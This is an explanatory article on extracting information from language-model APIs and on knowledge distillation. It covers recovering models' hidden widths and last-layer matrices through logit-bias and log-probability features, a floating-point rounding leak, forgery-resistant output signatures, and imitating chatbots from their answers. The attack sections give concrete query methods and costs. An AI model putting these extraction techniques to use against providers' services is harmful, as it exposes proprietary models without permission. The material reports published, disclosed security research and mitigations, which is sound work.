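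To check their results on open models, they chose the G that best aligned the recovered matrix with the true one and measured the remaining difference. For LLaMA 65B the typical error per entry was 0.00005, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

### Rebuilding logits from a few log-probabilities

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens. It also let users add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens, which developers use to block words or steer the output. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features. They added the same large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the token R that would have come first anyway. The softmax subtracts the same number from all five, so it cancels when the copier compares any token i with R:

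zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Here y is the log-probability that the interface returns. Suppose R has a logit of 9, token i has a logit of 2, and a bias of 10 is added to i. If the other tokens are negligible, the interface returns about −0.05 for i and −3.05 for R. Subtracting R's value from i's gives 3, and subtracting the bias gives −7, which is the true logit difference, 2 − 9.

Each query reveals four logits, so recovering a full response over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. The copier can find the model's width with fewer queries by tracking only slightly more tokens than the width. Once the copier has as many independent full responses as the model's width, it can calculate the rest of any new response from a similar number of its values. Finlayson and colleagues, who describe this shortcut, estimate that it reduces the calls needed for a new response from at least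 20,000 to about 800 for a model with a width of 4,096. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the same compression to reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's outputs.

An attacker who can set token biases but can't see log-probabilities can still find the logits by trial and error. If a token becomes the model's choice only when its bias exceeds 7, its logit is 7 below the top one. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind adjusts many tokens at once and needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities are visible. The number of queries can't fall much further, because an answer that names one of 300 tokens carries at most about 8.2 bits of information.

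### What the attack recovered

OpenAI gave the team permission to test five models and confirmed that all five widths were correct. At the company's request, the team didn't publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
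| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team extracted the full matrix only for ada and babbage, with typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007. The paper also lists GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable because of features their interfaces offered, but reports no extraction results for either.

In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 responses from a different version of GPT-3.5, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. The same query could return slightly different numbers, perhaps because OpenAI ran copies of the model on different hardware, so the researchers used the gap between the top two tokens to tell which copy had answered. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which would suggest a width in that range. They guessed 4,096 instead, because designers often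 choose powers of two and faulty responses would inflate the count. The preference for powers of two is weak evidence, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and GPT-2 XL has one of 1,600. They also suggested that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, but that figure depends on the guessed width.

Neither team recovered anything below the last layer. In LLaMA 7B that layer has about 131 million parameters, roughly 2% of the total, and it can't produce text without the layers that compute the hidden vector. The algebra used to recover the last layer doesn't work on the non-linear steps beneath it. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover a second layer and no immediate practical consequences of recovering the last one. However, the width of the hidden vector gives a rough clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

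Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found similar structure across whole passages: matrices of a model's logits for many combinations of prompts and responses also have approximately low rank. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) formally defines this property and studies how to learn models that have it. Exploiting this structure could help someone imitate a model's outputs, but it doesn't reveal the parameters of the deeper layers.

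### How the companies responded

According to the first team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never let users set a logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

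OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the top log-probabilities, which blocked the cheapest version of the attack. The trial-and-error version still worked, at roughly ten times the cost. Removing the bias setting would have stopped both but taken a useful tool away from developers. Carlini and colleagues also suggested disguising the width by adding extra dimensions filled with random noise, which they used to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide.

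Finlayson and colleagues doubted that providers needed to change anything. They argued that knowing a model's width wouldn't help a competitor build a better one, and that access to log-probabilities lets customers check what they are paying for. If a model's outputs change but stay within the same subspace, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has updated the last layer or replaced the model.

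### Outputs that identify their model

The subspace works as a signature because two models almost never share one. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small open model, lay in that checkpoint's subspace but not in those of the checkpoints just before and after it. However, the signature is easy to forge, because anyone who extracts the subspace can invent new outputs that lie in it.

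*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that is much harder to fake. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which places it on a sphere. The last layer then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. In the toy model, hidden vectors on a circle of radius 1 produce logits on an ellipse whose longest and shortest radii are 2.83 and 1.73. The researchers took outputs from four open models and adjusted them to fit one another's subspaces. Each output was still closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it.

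Forging this signature with known methods requires working out the ellipsoid. Five points determine an ellipse in a plane, but a model with a width of 4,096 requires about 8.4 million responses. The researchers estimated that collecting enough data would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo at September 2025 prices. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. For a typical model with 70 billion parameters, they extrapolated that the computation would take thousands of years, though their measurements stopped at a width of 256 and nobody has ruled out a faster method.

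They suggest that a trusted third party could hold a provider's ellipsoid and settle disputes over whether its model produced a harmful output. The third party would need the log-probabilities, because the text alone doesn't carry the signature. The check also wouldn't expose a student trained on another model's text, because the student has its own last layer and therefore its own ellipsoid. Detecting that kind of copying requires other methods, such as watermarks.

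### A leak through rounding

Even complete probabilities don't reveal the overall level of the logits. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that a copier can still find this level from the chosen tokens alone if the interface accepts logit biases. This works because computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two, such as 32.

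Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 for one input, and 29.875 and 27.875 for another. The probabilities are the same for both inputs. The copier adds 2 to the first token's logit and very slightly more than 4 to the second's. For the first input, both totals round to exactly 32 and the tokens tie. For the second, the totals fall just below 32, where the computer can store finer differences, so the second token wins. If the service breaks ties in favour of the first token, it returns a different token for each input, and the copier can tell which input has the higher logits.

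If the copier knows the likely range of the logits, they can recover two of them exactly from at most 52 answers. Chen and Gong tested an extended version of this attack on a small Qwen model running in three widely used open-source serving programs. It succeeded on all 128 inputs in each program, averaging about 119 calls per input. In a separate experiment, they recovered the entire output matrix of a tiny model with 512 tokens and a width of 64, up to an invertible transformation. The smallest run took about 1.4 million token choices. They didn't test commercial services, whose vocabularies are some 200 times larger. Providers can prevent this leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias.

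### What interfaces return in 2026

The models in these experiments have largely disappeared from OpenAI's service. OpenAI withdrew the original ada and babbage in January 2024, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the other three models that Carlini and colleagues tested. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 to close on 23 October. The same October list includes gpt-4.1-nano, which could return the top 20 log-probabilities, according to a user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*

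By October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues considered OpenAI the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only through workarounds on a handful of models. A reply to Jiri_Podivin in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* confirmed that Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface didn't yet support log-probabilities, but it didn't cover Gemini's native interface.

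Reasoning models that don't return log-probabilities don't support logit bias either, according to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI models on its Azure service. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says the omission of log-probabilities began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Some reasoning models do return log-probabilities when users turn reasoning off. In January 2026, a developer reported in the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned them with reasoning effort set to "none", though not when the developer also required answers in a fixed data format. OpenAI's current model guide lists the "none" setting for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, so users can't get log-probabilities from Sol this way. Log-probabilities alone wouldn't restore the 2024 attack, which also needs a bias that changes which tokens appear in the list.

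## Compressing a large network into a small one

Developers who compress their own models can collect as many outputs as they like, including logits, because no interface limits them. Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil showed how to use such outputs in *Model Compression* (2006). At the time, many of the most accurate classifiers were ensembles, which combine the predictions of separately trained models. Ensembles take a lot of computation to use because every prediction requires running all their members. The researchers used an ensemble to label a large set of examples, then trained one small neural network on those labels.

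The small network needed far more examples than the original training data contained. True labels are expensive, but an ensemble can label any example, so the researchers generated new ones with an algorithm called MUNGE. For each example, MUNGE finds the most similar other example in the data. It then goes through the features one by one and, with a chosen probability, swaps the two examples' values, adding random noise to numerical ones. If a loan applicant is 40 and the most similar applicant is 44, a swap might give the first an age of 43 or 45. Because the two applicants were already alike, the new combination of features is usually realistic. Repeating the process produces a dataset many times the size of the original. *Model Compression and MUNGE*, a programming guide, shows how to implement the algorithm.

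Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues recount in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that this method compressed ensembles of thousands of simple components into single networks that matched or outperformed the ensembles.

### Softening the probabilities

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation and gave it a more general form. They pointed out that even the probabilities of very unlikely answers show which things a classifier treats as similar. For example, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and an even smaller one to "carrot".

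These probabilities are often too small to affect training. A teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The cross-entropy loss weights each class by the teacher's probability, so the student would barely notice the difference. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide all the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

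qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together without changing their order, as three classes with logits of 5, 2 and 0 show:

| Temperature | Logit 5 | Logit 2 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.569 | 0.269 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 0.379 | 0.326 | 0.295 |

For the first handwritten 2, a temperature of 20 turns the probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ into 0.27 and 0.19, if we ignore the other seven digits. These values are large enough to affect training, so the student can learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. A copier without the logits can get the same softened probabilities by raising each ordinary probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one, as long as the copier sees all the probabilities precisely enough.

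If the true labels are also available, the student can learn from both. Hinton and colleagues combine two losses:

L = w·H(y, q₁) + (1 − w)·T²·H(p_T, q_T)

H is the cross-entropy, y is the true label, and w sets the balance between the two parts. The first part compares the true label with q₁, the student's probabilities at temperature 1. The second compares p_T and q_T, the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T. The researchers usually got the best results with a much lower weight on the true labels. A small student can't match the teacher exactly, and the true labels push its remaining errors towards the right answer. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

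The factor T² keeps the balance stable when the temperature changes. Training adjusts each student logit in proportion to the gradient, which is how steeply the loss changes with that logit. For the soft labels, without the factor, the gradient is

(1/T)·(qᵢ − pᵢ)

A higher temperature shrinks this twice. It increases the T in the denominator, and it also brings the teacher's and student's probabilities closer together. When T is large, the gradient is approximately

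(zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N·T²)

where zᵢ is the student's logit, vᵢ is the teacher's, and N is the number of classes. This assumes that each model's logits average zero. At a temperature of 20 the T² in the denominator is 400, so without the correction the soft labels would have very little influence beside the true ones.

The approximation also shows that, at high temperatures, distillation pulls each student logit directly towards the teacher's. At lower temperatures, distillation largely ignores classes with very negative logits. Those logits may contain useful knowledge, but they may also be noisy because the teacher's training hardly constrained them.

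### Recognising digits absent from training

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on photographs of handwritten digits. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each. While training it, the researchers randomly switched off units (a technique called dropout) and shifted the pictures by up to two pixels. Both steps discourage a network from memorising its examples. The students had 800 units per layer.

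| Network | Training | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Large | True labels, with dropout and shifted pictures | 67 |
| Small | True labels only | 146 |
| Small | True labels and the teacher's soft labels at T = 20 | 74 |

Training the small network on soft labels closed about nine-tenths of the gap between it and the large one. The small network gained much of the benefit of the large network's more varied training, even though only the large network had trained on shifted pictures.

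The best temperature depended on the student's size. With at least 300 units per layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results. With only 30 units, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which suggests that a very small student does better if it ignores the most negative logits.

In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test pictures of a 3 correctly, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for other digits, some of which partly resemble a 3. Most of its errors occurred because the bias for the class "3" was too low. When the researchers then raised that bias by 3.5, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s, though this somewhat overstates its accuracy because they chose the adjustment using the test pictures. A student trained only on 7s and 8s got 47.3%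 of all test digits wrong, which fell to 13.2% after a similar correction. Soft labels can therefore teach a student about classes for which it has no examples.

The speech experiment was closer to commercial use. Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks on about 2,000 hours of spoken English, starting each from different random parameters. Each network had about 85 million parameters and the same design as an older model from Android's voice search. They then distilled the ten into one network of the same size.

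| System | Short sound segments classified correctly | Words transcribed wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ten networks averaged | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| One distilled network | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The distilled network kept 1.9 points of the ensemble's 2.2-point gain in classification and needed a tenth of the computation to run. It also kept all of the ensemble's small improvement in transcription.

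### Students that do not match their teachers

Hinton and colleagues measured their students' accuracy but not how often the students agreed with their teachers. Stanton and colleagues measured both. In an easy case, they trained a small teacher on 200 handwritten digits, which made it about 85% accurate, and then used it to label up to about 750,000 images for a student of the same design. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images.

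The result was very different on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The teacher was a larger network this time, and the student had the same design. Agreement between them stayed below 80% even with the largest training set. When the student trained on fewer pictures, it was more accurate than the teacher, which was possible only because it didn't fully match the teacher. As the researchers added pictures, agreement rose and the student's accuracy fell. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was more accurate than any one of them, agreement and accuracy rose together, though a large gap in agreement remained.

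The students had enough capacity to match their teachers, so Stanton and colleagues looked for other causes. More varied training pictures helped only a little, with agreement reaching 86% at best for an ensemble of five. The main problem was optimisation, the process that adjusts the student's parameters. In a simpler test with a smaller network, after 300 passes through the training data, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the pictures in that data. After 5,000 passes, agreement rose to 83%.

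The student in this test could have matched the teacher perfectly, because it could have had the same parameters. The researchers started the student from mixtures of the teacher's parameters and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training settled on a poor match. At 37.5% or more, agreement on the training pictures rose to nearly 100%. A copier with black-box access can't start this way, because it doesn't have the teacher's parameters. Starting the student from the same random parameters the teacher started with made no difference, and the two agreed on about 77% of test pictures either way.

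Stanton and colleagues also showed why high agreement is weak evidence of copying. They trained some students on one teacher's outputs, then compared them with a second teacher not used in their training. These students often agreed with the second teacher almost as much as its own students did. Two accurate models will agree on most inputs because both are right.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that fidelity and accuracy are more closely linked when data are scarce. On small datasets, the students that agreed most with their teachers also gained the most accuracy over ordinary training. Their agreement was always below 100%, so a student can benefit from following its teacher without copying it exactly.

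### When distillation beats ordinary training

A student trained with a teacher may do better than one trained on the same data without one, but running the teacher also takes computing power, which a developer could instead spend on training the student for longer. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared the two options using language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. They measured each model's cross-entropy (lower is better) on new text.

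Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact formula, but this rule is enough for an example. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens with help from a teacher with 7 billion parameters that was trained on 140 billion tokens.

| What the developer pays for | Operations | Tokens that would buy in ordinary training |
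|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 20 billion |
| Training the student and running an existing teacher | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 67 billion |
| Training the student, and training and running the teacher | 6.3 × 10²¹ | about 1 trillion |

The study found that ordinary training gives a better model for the same computing power if the developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student. If the teacher already exists, or the developer also needs it for something else, distillation is better until computing power reaches a level that rises with the student's size, where ordinary training catches up. Large laboratories are often well placed to distil because they have already trained a flagship model to sell.

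A copier gets the benefit of someone else's training and pays only for queries. Busbridge and colleagues gave their students the teacher's full probabilities for every token, so the limits they found may not apply to students that see only text.

### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

Busbridge and colleagues write the student's loss as the teacher's loss plus a term that measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher has a lower loss, but its predictions are harder to imitate, which raises the imitation term. If a stronger teacher's loss is 0.10 lower but the imitation term is 0.15 higher, the student's loss is 0.05 higher. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

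The gap reflects how well the teacher can learn compared with the student, which depends on how long each trains as well as on their sizes. The strongest available teacher is therefore not always the best, though larger students can make use of stronger teachers. Some students in the study outperformed weaker teachers.

Their results also differed from Hinton and colleagues' on temperature. For these language models, a temperature of 1 gave the best students.

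### Letting the student write

Language models add another difficulty because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. A student trained only on fixed texts, even ones written by the teacher, does not learn to recover from its own mistakes. If it makes an error early in an answer, it must continue from text unlike its training data, which makes further errors more likely.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, avoid this by training the student on its own answers. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a model's way of choosing its next action. The procedure has three steps:

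1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and the answer, and calculates the probabilities it would have given to the next token at each position.
3. A training program compares these with the student's probabilities, adjusts the student to bring the two closer, and starts again with new answers.

*On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares ways of training a student model to ways of learning chess. Training on the teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your own moves.

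A common measure of the difference between student and teacher is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σᵥ s(v)·log(s(v)/t(v))

Here s(v) and t(v) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token v at the same position. The measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A version that needs less computation uses only the token the student generated and gives it a penalty of log s − log t. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the penalty is about 3.9. If the teacher gave it 0.8, the penalty is about −0.47, so training makes the student more likely to generate it again.

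Swapping s and t in the formula gives the forward KL divergence, which training on soft labels minimises. The choice between the two divergences matters when the student is too small to match the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and the student can only spread its probability evenly or concentrate it on the first token.

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
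|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favours a student that spreads its probability evenly, although that student would write the teacher's least likely token a third of the time. Reverse KL favours a student that commits to one good token, which makes its answers less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task. They distilled a model with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 to 800 million. On average, on-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods in summarising, 1.9 times as much in arithmetic and 1.7 times as much in translation.

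Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as pure arithmetic and failed to account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole answer a single score.

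More detailed feedback can make training much cheaper. Alibaba's Qwen team, in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), describes distilling large models into smaller ones with a tenth of the GPU time that their full training process would need. Thinking Machines Lab quotes the team's results for one small model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Training | Score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher outputs | 55.0% | not reported |
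| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab raised a student's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimated that further training on the teacher's text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computing power. That comparison is less certain than the Qwen one, because the company extrapolated the computing power needed to reach 70% with text rather than measuring it.

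The teacher's scores are more useful for some answers than for others. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, from Apple, compares them with an estimate of the ideal training signal. The scores matched it much more closely on the student's wrong attempts than on its right ones, where they tended to be noisy.

### Merging specialists into one model

Laboratories still distil large models into smaller ones. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Google did this for Gemma 3, and DeepSeek trained small student models on its R1 model's reasoning text. According to the article, most leading laboratories have also adopted a newer use of distillation, in which the teachers are usually no bigger than the student.

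Reinforcement learning in one subject can damage what a model has learned in another. To avoid this, developers make several copies of one base model and train each in a different subject, such as mathematics or programming. They then combine the specialists into one student through on-policy distillation. DeepSeek used this method in place of a combined reinforcement-learning stage (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). NVIDIA used more than ten specialist teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. *P²-MOPD* (2026) also lists Xiaomi and Kimi among the developers that use the approach.

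If each prompt goes to only one teacher, adding teachers doesn't increase the computation needed for scoring. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with twelve specialist teachers of 250 billion parameters each. They don't all fit on the graphics processors together, so the system keeps one there at a time and loads the others from ordinary memory when their subjects come up. The method also works for very small models. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes merging four specialists, in programming, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, into one student, which is then stored at lower precision.

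In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the merged student matched or exceeded the best specialist in most subjects. But simpler methods may do nearly as well. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned distillation on fixed texts matched on-policy distillation. Combining the specialists' parameters without further training gave most of the same gains.

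Some developers use another version of the student as the teacher, rather than a larger model. GLM-5's developers use an earlier version to restore abilities that later training has weakened. For Composer 2.5, the software company Cursor adds a hint about the desired behaviour to the model's input, then trains the model to respond the same way without the hint.

### Why the method needs the teacher's probabilities

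On-policy distillation requires the teacher to evaluate text the student wrote. *Open-MOPD* (2026) explains that a developer can feed the student's whole answer through the teacher in a single pass, which takes much less compute than having the teacher write its own answer. But that pass has to return at least the log-probability of each token the student wrote, including tokens the teacher would almost never have chosen.

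DeepSeek uses the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary because it considered estimates from single tokens too noisy and a source of unstable training, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position would take a lot of memory, so the system stores the teacher's final hidden vectors and calculates the logits when it needs them. In the larger V4 model, each hidden vector has 7,168 numbers, compared with 128,000 logits. Researchers used the same relationship between hidden vectors and logits to recover the width of OpenAI's models from their outputs.

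Most commercial interfaces don't provide these scores. Even log-probabilities for the words a model chooses itself don't show how it would rate a student's answer. The student may also split text into different tokens than the teacher. If one model treats "garbage truck" as two tokens and the other splits it into four, their probabilities don't correspond position by position. The four specialists behind MNN-Pocket avoid this problem by sharing a vocabulary.

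A copier who sees only the teacher's text can still ask the teacher to grade each of the student's answers, but one grade for a whole answer gives much less information than a score for every token. The copier can also fine-tune the student on the teacher's own answers, which requires only ordinary access to a chatbot.

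## Imitating chatbots from their answers alone

The standard way to train a student on a teacher's text comes from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted translation models small enough to run on a phone. They first tried word-level distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Because a translation has to work as a whole sentence, they also wrote down a loss for whole sentences:

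L = −Σₜ q(t|s)·log p(t|s)

Here s is the source sentence, t is a possible translation, and q and p are the probabilities that the teacher and student give it. The sum covers every possible translation, which is far too many to compute. Kim and Rush therefore kept a single term, for the best translation ŷ they could find by searching the teacher's outputs:

L ≈ −log p(ŷ|s) = −Σⱼ log p(ŷⱼ | s, ŷ₁…ŷⱼ₋₁)

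This is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, with the teacher's text in place of a human's. If the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three words of a translation, the probability of the whole translation is their product, 0.36, and the loss is 1.02. Training a chatbot uses the same formula, with a prompt in place of the source sentence and a reply in place of the translation.

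The shortcut discards much of the information in the teacher's distribution over outputs. A single output held, on average, only 1.3% of the English–German teacher's probability, and the student is not trained on the other translations. Each word is also only a hard label, so the student learns that the teacher wrote "house" but not that "home" was nearly as likely. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes the method as ordinary distillation over whole sentences at a temperature close to zero, where the most likely sentence gets all the weight. A copier can recover some of the missing information by requesting several answers to the same prompt, but each additional answer requires another query.

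Even so, the student trained on text did better than the one that matched word probabilities. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations. The last column shows the scores when each model searches among several candidate translations instead of always taking the most likely next word.

| English–German model | Parameters | Likeliest next word | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
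| Teacher | 221 million | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student, human translations only | 84 million | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Student, plus the teacher's word probabilities | 84 million | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Student, teacher's text | 84 million | 18.9 | 19.0 |

Kim and Rush suggest that a small student does better if it doesn't use parameters on every acceptable way to translate a sentence. The student they trained on the teacher's text put 16.9% of its probability on a single output, compared with 0.9% for the student trained on human translations. It translated better but was much worse at predicting what human translators had written, so it had learned a narrower range of translations.

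### Queries made of random words

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, found that a copier's questions needn't make sense. They copied versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT doesn't hold conversations, but developers could fine-tune it to classify text or to find the answer to a question in a passage.

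The researchers built some queries from random words and others from Wikipedia text. For tasks that compare two pieces of text, they added simple rules. For example, they made a question about a passage by picking random words from it, putting a word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark. They then fine-tuned their own copy of BERT on the target's answers. Each copy in the table used as many queries as the target had training examples, and the costs are estimates based on Google's prices.

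| Task | Queries | Cost | Target's score | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | training failed | 66.8 |

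The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the third task, where they measure word overlap with the correct answer. With fifty times as many queries, which cost about $516, the yes-or-no copy scored 72.7%. The target returned probabilities for the three classification tasks. When the researchers used only its chosen labels, accuracy with Wikipedia queries fell by less than one point, so hiding the probabilities would have done little to stop them.

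The attack worked mainly because the copier started from a model already pretrained on English text, so the queries had to convey only the task. To test this, Krishna and colleagues repeated the passage experiment with a small network that had no such pretraining. Trained on real questions and the target's answers, it scored 79.5, which shows that it was large enough to learn the task. With Wikipedia passages and nonsense questions, it scored only 58.9. The same change lowered BERT's score by just 4.5 points. A copy that started from XLNet, a stronger pretrained model, scored 89.2 when trained on the nonsense questions, higher than a copy that used the target's own design.

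Some of the nonsense queries also contained a pattern that a copy could learn from. The researchers trained five versions of the target and found that queries on which all five agreed made much better training data. People shown such queries matched the models' answers only 22% or 23% of the time, usually by looking for words that appeared in both the question and the passage. The copies still differed from the target. On new random-word queries, the passage copy's answers overlapped with the target's by only 50.5%.

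### Alpaca and Vicuna

In early 2023, Meta's LLaMA gave academics a strong pretrained model to start from, and ChatGPT was an obvious chatbot to imitate. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) described a chatbot they made at Stanford University for less than $600. They gave samples from a set of 175 human-written instructions and answers to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which generated 52,000 examples in the same style for under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

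Five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised the team, who warned that the test was small. Alpaca also seemed to invent facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which the city had not been since 1974.

LMSYS built *Vicuna* (2023) without querying ChatGPT itself. It fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The fine-tuning cost about $300. LMSYS claimed in its announcement that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but described the evaluation in a note as "fun and non-scientific".

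That figure came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which gave each answer to 80 questions a mark out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points and ChatGPT 693, or about 8.0 and 8.7 per question. The gap is more significant than it looks on this scale, because even LLaMA without fine-tuning averaged 6.4. LMSYS acknowledged that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics, and that GPT-4 wasn't very good at marking answers in those subjects.

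### Style copied more easily than ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such chatbots had really caught up with the proprietary models they imitated. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with about 37,000 ChatGPT answers from other public collections.

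About 70 paid raters compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern. But adding imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, and it barely improved scores on standard tests. The copies did no better than the original LLaMA models, and sometimes worse, on academic multiple-choice questions, factual questions and programming.

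The researchers made a second dataset by having ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions test. The table shows the percentage of that test's questions each model answered correctly.

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the targeted questions closed almost two-thirds of the larger model's gap with ChatGPT, while training on the broad conversations widened it. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one narrow behaviour is far more feasible than copying everything ChatGPT can do.

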